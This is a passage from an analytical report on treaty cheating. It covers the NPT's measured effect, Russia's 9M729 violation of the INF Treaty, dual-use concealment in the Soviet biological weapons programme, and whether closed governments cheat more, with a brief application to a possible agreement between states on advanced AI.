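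*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why the treaty's effect is so hard to measure. Some governments never wanted nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted them but joined because of pressure from allies or to obtain civilian nuclear technology. A later government may regret its predecessor's signature but stay in because leaving would reveal its plans. Outsiders cannot reliably tell these members apart, since all of them have reason to say they never wanted the weapons.

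Who joins a treaty can bias estimates of its effect in either direction. If most members have little interest in the banned weapons, they will comply whether or not the treaty restrains them, and it will look more effective than it is. If powerful states press the most suspect countries to join, more members will be potential cheats, and the treaty will look less effective than it is. Of 13 statistical studies that CSIS cites, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

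In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce selection bias by matching members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty with non-members that had a similar estimated likelihood of ratifying it and were alike in other respects. They treated each country in each year as a separate observation. In the matched sample, the estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

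Matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe, and governments try to hide a desire for nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that statistics may not be able to answer the causal question at all. Few states have sought nuclear weapons, and the dates of secret programmes are uncertain, so recoding a handful of cases can also change the findings of such studies.

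The 1.14 percent figure cannot be the rate at which typical members start programmes. The treaty now has about 185 non-nuclear members, so that rate would mean about two new programmes a year, but Baker counts seven in the treaty's whole history. The figure is more useful for comparing members with non-members than for forecasting.

Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, also regards the nonproliferation regime as a surprising success. People sometimes cite the low number of withdrawals as evidence for this. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea left the treaty in its first fifty years. But a state that is content with the treaty will stay in it, and so may one that is cheating and wants to avoid attention.

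### Who makes the accusation

The closest thing to an official count is the U.S. State Department's annual compliance review. It reports findings about particular countries but not how many states had the same obligations and met them. Adding up the findings in the 2025 edition would mix missing paperwork, such as Somalia's inspection agreement, with deliberate violations.

The review is also the work of one government, which judges its rivals on evidence that is often secret. Chayes and Chayes argue that all the violations Washington accused Moscow of each year were open to dispute, except the Krasnoyarsk radar. Baker describes Russia's allegations against the United States as relatively minor or tenuous. Governments have an incentive to spread false information about other states' nuclear activities, so a count of accusations partly measures hostility.

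A government with a motive to accuse may still be right. Moscow denied the Krasnoyarsk charge for years before admitting it was true. Governments can also have reasons to keep quiet about violations. Between the world wars, American officials knew of or suspected some Japanese naval violations, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively. An official list can therefore include doubtful cases and omit real ones.

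### A usable base rate

Nearly all members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their promise not to seek nuclear weapons, but several have secretly broken it. Supporters of the managerial view can point to the share of members that comply, and their critics to how often some member cheats. With 185 members, some violation is very likely even if each member has only a small chance of cheating.

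Seven known programmes among about 185 non-nuclear members is a rate of roughly 4 percent. But many of those members could not have built a weapon, so their compliance is weak evidence about states that could. The table shows how much the rate changes under two illustrative assumptions, which are not estimates: that only 60 members had the ability, or that half of all programmes remain unknown.

| Programmes counted | Share of all 185 members | Share of 60 capable members |
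|---|---|---|
| 7 known programmes | 4% | 12% |
| 14, if half remain unknown | 8% | 23% |

These are shares over about half a century, not annual risks. An agreement on advanced AI would mainly constrain states able to break it, so the right-hand column is the better starting point. If two such states each independently had a 12 percent chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheating would be about 23 percent.

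If Downs and colleagues are right, the figure should be higher for an agreement that requires leading states to stop work they are already doing and value highly. However, the three heavily inspected treaties between Washington and Moscow led to only one serious allegation of cheating, though at least two of them required large cuts. With so few cases, a careful reader could start by assuming that each capable state has between a one in twenty and a one in four chance of cheating over several decades. Because that range is so wide, the terms of the agreement and each state's situation should count for more than the historical average.

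## What a violator hopes to gain militarily

The military advantage a state can gain from a hidden stock of forbidden weapons depends on how much that stock would shift the balance. The size of that shift depends on how low the agreed limit is, as in Coe and Vaynman's example of warhead limits.

In *The strategy of conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) illustrated the effect of missile numbers with an attacker who wants to leave a rival with fewer than 100 missiles, too few to retaliate effectively. Only half of the attacker's missiles work. The first two columns below give his figures. The third shows how many missiles the attacker would have to hide if both sides had the same legal limit.

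| Missiles each side may keep | Missiles the attacker must fire | Missiles it must hide |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 | a few |
| 400 | just over 800 | just over 400 |
| 800 | just over 2,400 | just over 1,600 |

Real arsenals include submarines and missiles with several warheads, so the exact numbers mean little. But a low limit makes a small breach more rewarding. At a limit of zero, compliant countries have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), Schelling predicted that many countries in such a world would keep plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice, and that whoever finished first would use them to coerce others.

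The size of a violator's head start also depends on how quickly it can build weapons. The United States took about five years to build its first nuclear weapons, but a state that has made them before might need only weeks.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

Russia's 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8, offered a much smaller gain. It is a cruise missile, which flies like a small pilotless aircraft, and can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. The United States concluded that it could fly well beyond the INF Treaty's 500-kilometre limit when launched from land.

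The 9M729 gave Russia a longer reach in Europe than its legal Iskander missiles, which could hit Poland and the Baltic states but not targets across Eastern Europe. The Congressional Research Service notes that a range of 2,000 kilometres would cover Germany, and 3,000 would cover most other NATO members. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites an estimate of 2,500 kilometres for the 9M729. Its mobile launchers are fairly easy to hide and can fire from deep inside Russia.

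Moscow also had reasons to want such missiles in Asia. China never joined the treaty and built hundreds of missiles in the range it banned. Russia Matters points out that the Chinese units threatening American bases in East Asia could easily attack eastern Russia instead.

The INF Treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and Russia had many of those. In October 2015, Russian ships in the Caspian Sea legally fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria more than 1,500 kilometres away. James Mattis, shortly before he became U.S. defence secretary in 2017, wrote that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage". Russia's force of banned missiles was also small. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that Washington counted four battalions in 2019 and that Russia may since have added a fifth.

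*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 statement from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, is the fullest public account of how Russia hid the 9M729 programme. It estimates that Russia probably began secret development by the mid-2000s. The treaty let a state test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The design bureau, Novator, was also working on similar legal missiles, which provided further cover.

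This disguise helps explain why the American accusation took so long. The United States saw tests in 2008, but Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, testified that only later flights showed that the missile was ground-launched. The Obama administration told Congress in late 2011, confronted Russia in May 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. Two senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect the New START treaty, which the Senate was debating in 2010. The Congressional Research Service thinks analysts probably just needed data from more than a few flights.

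For years Washington did not name the missile publicly, and Russian officials said they did not know what Washington was talking about. They acknowledged the 9M729 only after the Trump administration published its name in late 2017, and then claimed it could fly no more than 480 kilometres. *A Russian View of the U.S. INF Withdrawal* (2019), by Victor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's strategic missile force, defends that figure. Esin writes that the missile has the same engines and fuel load as an older, legal model but a heavier warhead, and that troops cannot add fuel because the missile leaves the factory in a sealed tube. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile near Moscow. American officials stayed away, arguing that a static display could not establish its range.

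The dispute was therefore about whether the same missile had flown from both launchers. Mizin (2018) reports in *Saving the INF Treaty* that Russian negotiators defended the flights by citing the treaty's clause on fixed test launchers. But that clause protects only missiles not meant for use on land, so it could not cover long flights by the 9M729. According to ODNI, Russia refused to answer questions about those flights.

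Better evidence came from the war in Ukraine. On 5 October 2025 a missile hit a village near Lviv, more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory, and left fragments marked 9M729. Ukrainian officials said it had flown over 1,200 kilometres. Russia could have modified the missile after the INF Treaty ended, but the most likely explanation is that the American accusation of a violation was correct.

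Russia in turn accused the United States of breaking the treaty with the target missiles it used to test its defences, with its armed drones, and with its missile-defence base in Romania, which used a type of naval launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Washington replied that the treaty allowed old rocket stages to be used in research, that drones return to base and so are not missiles, and that nobody had fired a ground-launched cruise missile from those launchers.

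Russia's complaint about the base in Romania was its most substantial. The U.S. Army has since built Typhon, a land-based system that can fire Tomahawks from a variant of the launcher used at that base. This makes Russia's worry easier to understand, though it does not show that the base broke the treaty.

In January 2019 Russia offered to demonstrate the 9M729 if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Washington insisted that Russia destroy the missile. President Trump had already announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw from the treaty, citing China's missiles as well as Russia's violation. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Esin regards the violation as a pretext for a decision that was really about China, and it is hard to tell how much of the American response was punishment.

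After the withdrawal, President Vladimir Putin promised not to deploy such missiles in any region before the United States did. NATO governments rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia dropped the promise in August 2025, citing Typhon deployments in the Philippines and Australia. It had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine twice in 2022, and it fired 23 more between August and October 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported at least four more launches on 17 February 2026.

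### Why Moscow did not simply leave

Russia could have left the INF Treaty legally, and its leaders openly discussed doing so. Putin and several top officers raised the possibility in 2000. The defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, sounded out his American counterpart about it in 2005, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. The chief of the general staff, Yuri Baluyevsky, called withdrawal inevitable if Washington went ahead with missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007).

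The simplest explanation for why Russia cheated instead of withdrawing is that cheating kept the United States bound by the treaty. ODNI takes this view, and Schneider, in *Arms Control*, argues that violation was the better option for Moscow as long as Washington kept complying. Esin denies that Russia cheated, but his fears support this explanation. He warns that American missiles in the Baltic states could strike Russia within one to four minutes and leave it unable to retaliate as planned. A government with these fears had good reason to want the treaty to keep restraining the United States, which it did for more than ten years after the first tests.

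Weitz (2015), in *Moscow and INF*, suggests that Russia may have wanted Washington to leave the INF Treaty first and take the blame. That partly happened. The European Union criticised Trump's decision to withdraw, but NATO governments still held Russia responsible for the breach. Weitz also thinks that Russian leaders may have hoped to avoid early discovery. This fits Russia's careful disguise of the tests better, since hiding them made little sense if the plan was to provoke a withdrawal.

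*The INF Treaty*, an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, argues that Russia decided to cheat after a diplomatic effort failed. In 2007 Russia, with American support, invited other countries to accept the treaty's limits, and none joined. If American intelligence is right about the dates, however, secret development had probably begun before that, so the failure might explain why Russia continued but not why it started.

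Mizin doubts that the violation was deliberate and thinks it was probably brinkmanship, perhaps meant to make Washington more flexible about missile defence. But such pressure works only if the other side knows about the weapon, and Russia admitted that the missile existed only after Washington had named it.

For a violation to be deliberate, the leadership must also have known about it. American officials believed that only a small number of Russians originally knew about the programme. The American think tank NIPP (2021) thinks Putin must have been among them, partly because senior Soviet ministers knew about Krasnoyarsk from the beginning. This argument from analogy is weaker evidence than an internal document like Katayev's memo. But Russia deployed the missile after years of formal American complaints, so the leadership must at least have chosen to continue.

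### Overweight cruisers

Less was at stake when states cheated on the interwar naval treaties. The Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of eight inches. The Japanese *Atago* and the Italian *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by a fifth, or roughly 2,000 tons, which designers could use for thicker armour or stronger engines. The extra weight made each cruiser better, but across twelve such ships it would have equalled only about two extra cruisers. Each ship also took years to build, which gave rivals time to respond.

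American officials, already held back by domestic politics, also had little reason to risk the whole agreement over a few thousand secret tons on a cruiser. The extra tonnage did not threaten the limit on battleships, which was the agreement's most valuable part. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments could check that limit reliably through espionage, without inspections.

When Japan wanted a ship that would matter more militarily, it openly left the treaty system before building the giant battleship *Yamato*, so it no longer needed to pretend to obey the limits.

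### Advantage, insurance and readiness

Governments can want the same forbidden weapon for different reasons. A government seeking an advantage wants its rival to stay bound by the agreement while it builds enough weapons to change the outcome of a war or crisis. ODNI interprets Russia's 9M729 missile this way, as part of an effort to coerce European members of NATO.

A government may instead cheat to protect itself against a rival it suspects of already cheating. Vaynman notes in *Enemies in Agreement* that a state that wrongly expects restraint, and so fails to match a threat, can lose more than it would have spent on arming. Some Soviet officials reportedly justified their secret biological weapons programme by claiming that the Americans had one too.

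The Romanian base that Russia complained about became operational in May 2016, about a decade after secret work on the 9M729 probably began. Insurance against the base could therefore have been a reason to deploy the missile that December, but not to develop it. Fear of Chinese missiles fits the dates better. But China had promised nothing, so it was not cheating, and the treaty allowed withdrawal for this kind of changed circumstance.

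A third motive is to keep the skills to rearm later. A government may preserve designs, engineers and trained crews without building many weapons. Germany did this in the 1920s, when it secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union despite the Versailles ban on military aircraft and tanks. This motive does little to explain the 9M729, because Novator could legally keep its engineers in practice by designing cruise missiles for ships.

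These motives call for different remedies. A government that cheats as insurance may stop if its rival lets inspectors in and proves its compliance. The same openness would only reassure a government seeking an advantage that its rival was still bound by the agreement. Allowing some research might satisfy a state that wants to preserve skills, but it would also shorten the time the state needs to build the weapon.

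Outsiders often cannot tell whether a state is cheating for insurance or for advantage, because a secret stock built as insurance still gives its owner an advantage if the rival was complying. The rival may then conclude that it needs insurance too.

### Valuable weapons that states gave up

High military value alone does not make states cheat. States often give up weapons they have little use for, but the INF Treaty covered modern missiles that both sides took seriously. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 654 SS-20s, the weapon that had most alarmed Western Europe. The United States had destroyed 846, including 234 Pershing IIs, whose precision worried Moscow.

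Because the missiles were valuable, each side gained by removing the other's but was also tempted to break the agreement. By the 2000s Russia no longer faced American missiles of this kind and could more easily take that benefit for granted, while several of its neighbours were building their own. In 2013 Putin called the Soviet decision to give up the missiles "questionable at best". The benefit Russia received for its restraint had probably changed more than the missiles' military value.

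The treaty's inspections had also lapsed, and the joint commission that handled disputes stopped meeting in 2003, shortly before Russia probably began work on the 9M729. Inspectors confined to listed sites might have missed the new programme anyway. But the treaty became less useful to Moscow in the same few years that monitoring weakened, so we cannot tell from this case which change mattered more.

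## How civilian work hides a weapons programme

Russia hid the 9M729 behind similar missiles that the INF Treaty allowed. Civilian industry can hide weapons work in the same way, because almost every weapon resembles some civilian technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least some civilian use, so being "dual use" does not explain why some agreements work better than others. They instead ask how hard it is to tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how much else inspectors would see while they checked.

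### Telling military from civilian use

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes.

The most obvious way to tell military work from civilian work is by its physical properties. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a medical laboratory and a weapons laboratory may study the same microbe.

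Some weapons need their own equipment and methods, but others share them with civilian industry, which can hide their development. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the civilian and military paths separate only when engineers start building the weapon itself.

Where and how a state deploys a technology can reveal whether its use is civilian or military, even when the hardware looks similar. In the early 1960s the superpowers launched both space rockets and long-range missiles from similar pads above ground. Later they put the missiles in buried silos, so satellite images could show which was which.

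Finally, the speed of conversion is how quickly a state could turn the civilian version into a weapon. If conversion takes years, other states have more time to notice it.

When these attributes conflict, Vaynman and Volpe decide which matters most and give the technology an overall score of high or low. A low score means that other states need to monitor more closely. As a senior American official explained in 1967, during negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, foreign intelligence could often find a nuclear plant but usually could not determine what went on inside without an inspection.

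### What inspectors would see

Integration is how widely a technology has spread through a state's armed forces and economy. It tends to be high when a technology has many uses and additional units are cheap.

Vaynman and Volpe use drones to show why inspections are risky for the inspected state when its civilian and military work are integrated. Inspectors who check that a civilian factory makes no armed drones may also learn how other military drones work and how many the factory could produce in a war. A rival could use this to choose targets or plan sabotage, and its companies could copy commercial designs. Nuclear plants are expensive, have few uses and usually stand apart from other facilities, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

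When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is highly integrated into both sectors, any monitoring close enough to catch cheating may be too intrusive for at least one side to accept.

### Twenty-four technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested this theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry them, since the Industrial Revolution. They scored each on both dimensions and examined what happened when governments tried to limit it. Some technologies changed over time or took several forms, so the study has 29 cases.

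| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | What governments managed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Limits that each side could check from outside |
| High | High | 16 | Many limits, with restricted inspections or none |
| Low | Low or mixed | 6 | Some narrow bans, and some with intrusive inspections |
| Low | High or mixed | 5 | One agreement, without verification |

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because their space programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. Washington wanted to inspect both missile and space facilities, and Moscow refused. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell Soviet missiles from space rockets, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the arms talks of the 1970s.

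Warships are easy to distinguish from civilian ships, but their production is highly integrated with the rest of the navy and with commercial shipping. Inspecting a shipyard would therefore reveal a great deal about both, which helps explain why the interwar naval treaties had no inspectors. Foreign intelligence could recognise a cruiser but was less able to tell that it exceeded the treaty weight limit. Distinguishability measures only how easily a weapon can be told apart from civilian technology, so cruise missiles also rate high, even though a state can hide a forbidden missile among legal ones.

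Civilian nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from military nuclear technology, but nuclear technology has few uses, so governments accepted intensive inspections. In 1967 West German officials worried that Moscow would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets. But they raised no concern about the rest of the country's defences, and they saw inspections as a way to show Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

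Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology after 1953 and space technology after 1970. Anti-satellite weapons are one example, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators often asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed to verify the ban could create an "unacceptable risk". Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

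The study's main strength is that it covers a whole population of weapons, so Vaynman and Volpe could not pick only the examples that suited them. They also left out components and supporting technologies, such as semiconductors and railways. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone, and governments had never seriously considered limiting them, so including them would have exaggerated the support for the theory.

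But the scores are still judgements, and chemicals and biotechnology show how much can depend on them. In both, military work is hard to distinguish from civilian work, and both are widely integrated in the economy but little integrated in armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless put chemicals in the group where agreement is possible and biotechnology in the dead zone, because chemical companies came to accept inspections while biotechnology companies opposed them. The explanation is plausible, since the chemical industry was older and had fewer secrets to lose. But relying on it means the classification rests partly on evidence from the negotiations it is supposed to explain.

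Other factors also affect outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe treat several cases as neutral, including torpedoes and railway guns, because the victors in a war imposed the limits. With only two cases in one group and five in another, reclassifying one or two could change the pattern noticeably.

The study also explains much more about which agreements governments make than about which ones they break. If governments avoid agreements where cheating would be easy to hide, good civilian cover will mostly prevent treaties rather than lead to violations. The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception in the dead zone, since governments signed it anyway, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale.

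### The Soviet decision

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. In 1969 Britain proposed a separate treaty to ban them, and President Nixon ended the American offensive programme. Moscow opposed the proposal until 1971. At the end of that year, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Soviet diplomats signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. When it took effect in 1975, Moscow declared that it had no such weapons.

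The original documents on the decision remain secret. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) reconstructs it largely from interviews with scientists in the civilian part of the programme. None of them had the clearance to know how the top leaders reasoned, so there is better evidence about who pressed for the programme than about why the leaders agreed.

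Zilinskas gives most credit to two men. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and party member who advised the leadership on science and feared that the Soviet Union was falling far behind the West in genetics. He reportedly wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to propose using the new genetic methods for weapons. Former colleagues said he cared little about weapons and wanted money for biology. He may have remarked that nobody would fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is unsure the quotation is genuine.

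The other was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing biological weapons programme. Some officers thought the programme had produced little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Ovchinnikov's proposal gave Smirnov a new argument for it. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked military questions and generally left them to the Defence Ministry, but Ovchinnikov seems to have impressed him.

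The programme's military purpose is still unclear. Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff wanted a surprise weapon for use after a nuclear exchange with the United States, or against China's much larger population. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) raise the possibility that the military and the arms industry were running an acquisition programme "run amok", with enormous factories and no settled plan for using what they made.

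The violation was nonetheless deliberate, because the top leadership approved it and later leaders knew about it. Leitenberg reports that Politburo papers prove Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, knew of the programme while denying it to Western governments.

### The belief that the Americans were cheating too

The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists that the United States still had an offensive programme and that the Soviet Union therefore needed one. KGB officers never presented evidence, according to the University of Maryland slides. Scientists at military institutes heard about the convention, but those at civilian institutes later claimed that nobody had told them about it. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the convention had taken effect but did not print the articles containing the ban.

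American intelligence had encouraged the Soviet belief that the United States still had an offensive biological weapons programme. From 1965 the FBI and the U.S. Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, they used a double agent to claim that the offensive work was continuing in secret. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

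Leitenberg and Zilinskas's joint history suggested that a false belief about American weapons may have led Moscow to expand one part of its programme, according to Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But Leitenberg later told Congress that, in his judgement, the deception behind this belief had not affected the decision to violate the convention. None of his Soviet interviewees gave him reason to think it had, and the Central Committee papers he obtained contain no mention of it. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence of what leaders believed in 1971.

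Soviet suspicion of a hidden American programme was hard to remove because weapons work is hard to tell apart from civilian research. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Even a thorough visit could not have ruled out that the work had moved to universities and drug companies, as Zilinskas thinks Smirnov argued it had. A civilian industry can therefore give one state a reason to cheat even if its rival is not using that industry as cover. But Soviet intelligence failed for two decades to find an American programme, so fear of one is a less convincing explanation for the later years of the Soviet programme.

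### Biopreparat

Most of the new programme was housed in civilian institutions. Leitenberg identifies four main parts: the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and Biopreparat, a new organisation that officially developed drugs and vaccines. Together they had 40 to 50 research and production sites. Biopreparat secretly reported to the General Staff directorate that ran the weapons programme.

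The Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry that grew microbes to make medicines and animal feed, so new laboratories and factories did not stand out. In 1974 the leadership also ordered the development of biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry, which gave biologists a legitimate reason to acquire Western methods.

Each Biopreparat institute had several layers of cover, which officials called legends. The University of Maryland slides describe what people at each level heard:

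| Audience | Explanation | Status under the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Local people and outsiders | The institute does civilian work | Allowed |
| Staff who needed to know more | It develops defences against biological weapons | Allowed |
| A few staff with special clearance | It develops biological weapons | Forbidden |

About 15 percent of the work really was civilian. Only 30 of the 4,200 employees at Vector, a virus research institute, had the special clearance. But Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the programme, thought anyone working there could have guessed its purpose.

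Estimates of the programme's size vary considerably. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, recalled that it had about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities, more than half of the whole programme. That would put the total below 64,000. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls the programme by far the largest of its kind in any nation. Another page from the Federation puts the total at 25,000 to 32,000. That page also describes Biopreparat's staff as split roughly evenly between weapons and cures, whereas the slides put the peaceful share at 15 percent. Some of the disagreement may come from how each source counts defensive research and people who worked on both.

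Leitenberg also lists at least seven or eight plants that were to start making weapons if Moscow ordered it before a major war. Inspectors visiting one in peacetime might have found plenty of suspicious capacity but no weapons.

President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, but Zilinskas notes that Russian officials have since gone back to claiming that the work was purely defensive.

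### What the convention lacked

The British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included a ban on research and on-site checks, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. Members may still work for peaceful purposes with organisms that could be used as weapons, so the legality of a laboratory's work can depend on what its directors intend. This means a state could admit nearly everything it was doing and lie only about the reason.

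Moscow would not have accepted intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe add that Washington saw little need for them, because it had concluded that biological weapons had little military use and assumed that the Soviet Union would have few reasons to cheat. Washington had misjudged the first of the five conditions, military value. Vaynman and Volpe think the United States might never have accepted the convention if it had understood Soviet intentions better.

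They also argue that inspections would have exposed too many commercial secrets, but this explanation fits later negotiations better than those of 1972. By their own account, civilian uses of biotechnology expanded rapidly only after a 1973 breakthrough in genetic engineering, and American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. Trade secrets mattered more in the 1990s, when members tried to add a verification agreement. The United States rejected the draft in 2001.

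The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for more than fifteen years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. An accident at Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicions, but Western governments learned the extent of the weapons programme only from defectors.

### Does good cover cause cheating?

Civilian cover should matter only to governments already tempted to cheat, since others have no reason to pay for a weapon. In the earlier worked example, deterring cheating requires a detection probability of about 0.32 in each period. A government that faces a probability of 0.5 will therefore comply, while one whose civilian industry reduces it to 0.2 will cheat.

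The nuclear record supports the view that civilian work plays a limited role in hiding weapons programmes. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, yet nearly all non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have complied, probably in part because inspections made civilian work less useful as cover. For states that cheated at secret sites, a civilian programme was probably more useful as a source of trained people and an excuse for buying equipment than as a place to hide the weapons work.

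Civilian work can hide a weapons programme even when there are inspections. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to decide which machines in Germany's roughly 7,000 factories were for making weapons, although many could also make civilian goods. One company, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under the guise of railway development.

The United States had signed the same convention as the Soviet Union, faced the same lack of inspectors and had a more advanced biological industry in which to hide a weapons programme, but it gave up its weapons. Its leaders saw little military use for them. In Moscow, influential scientists and a general had their own reasons to argue for the programme, and they could do so in secret. Two countries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but the ability to hide a programme did not decide the outcome by itself.

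Zilinskas lists six factors behind the Soviet decision, and two of them concern concealment: the existing civilian industry and the high probability that the programme would stay secret. The others include the old programme's supporters, the scientists' lobbying and the military's habit of copying Western technology, which could explain why Moscow wanted the weapons. The prospect of secrecy also helps explain why it signed the ban, since Moscow gave up little by joining the convention if it could continue in secret, and the treaty still bound everyone else.

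## Whether closed governments cheat more

Critics of arms control often expect closed governments to cheat more than democracies do, because in a closed system a small group decides policy and the state controls what people may publish and where they may travel. The Soviet leaders who approved the biological weapons programme, for example, had no opposition party or independent newspaper to worry about.

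### How a closed system could help a violator

In a country with a free press, a reporter can investigate a suspicious factory, and opposition politicians have a motive to ask about it in parliament. If the state runs the newspapers, foreign governments have to find the factory themselves, and travel restrictions keep their diplomats away from it.

Harsh punishment also discourages employees from talking, which matters most in a large programme. If each of 1,000 employees independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the secret in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 63 percent. If fear of prison cut each person's chance to one in ten thousand, it would fall to about 10 percent.

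Closed governments also have fewer officials who can stop a programme. In some dictatorships the ruler has to keep party leaders or generals content, while in others one person dominates the state. Way and Weeks (2014) call the second kind personalist in *Making It Personal*. A personalist ruler can fund weapons that other powerful people would rather not pay for. North Korea kept spending on its nuclear programme in the 1990s while many of its people starved.

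A dictator may also face few consequences at home for getting caught, and can blame the resulting hardship on foreign enemies. But the evidence is mixed. Way and Weeks cite a study in which sanctions destabilised personalist dictators more than party or military rulers, perhaps because personalist dictators rely on money from abroad. They add that party and military rulers may risk sanctions only when they have strong support at home.

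### Innocent reasons for secrecy

A closed government may refuse inspectors even when it has nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors may include spies who recruit informants, help organise a coup or note targets for air strikes. A ruler who fears overthrow therefore has a reason to keep inspectors out, and this is how Coe and Vaynman explain Iraq's obstruction after the Gulf War.

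Democracies have similar worries. Between the world wars Britain resisted the inspections that a comprehensive limit on arms would have required, because they might have revealed how weak its forces were. France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker.

Refusing inspection is stronger evidence of cheating when compliant states rarely refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 percent of closed states cheat and that all of the cheaters refuse inspection. If 10 percent of the compliant states also refuse, 58 percent of refusals come from cheaters. If 80 percent of them refuse, the share falls to 15 percent. So if closed governments nearly always keep inspectors out, a refusal by one of them is weak evidence of a violation, though the other parties still can't confirm that that state is complying.

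### Personal dictators and nuclear programmes

Most statistical studies before Way and Weeks found that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. One found that democracies were more likely to do so, perhaps because voters often favor having the bomb. Way and Weeks thought these studies had missed an effect by treating all dictatorships alike.

Personalist dictators may want nuclear weapons more than other rulers do. These dictators often fear their own generals, so they keep the army weak and divided, which leaves them exposed to foreign attack. Because scientists build the bomb, it could deter an invasion without strengthening officers who might stage a coup.

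*Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), a draft of the published article, covered up to 195 countries between 1946 and 2009. Way and Weeks identified personalist governments by asking eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. By this measure Stalin and Mao were personalist dictators, but Nikita Khrushchev, whose own party removed him, was not. Their main analyses used two lists of dates for nuclear programmes, one that Way had compiled earlier with Sonali Singh and one by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke.

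| Comparison | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years spent pursuing nuclear weapons, personalist dictatorships | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| The same share, all other governments | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuing them in a given year, personalist relative to others | 5.0 times | 6.1 times |
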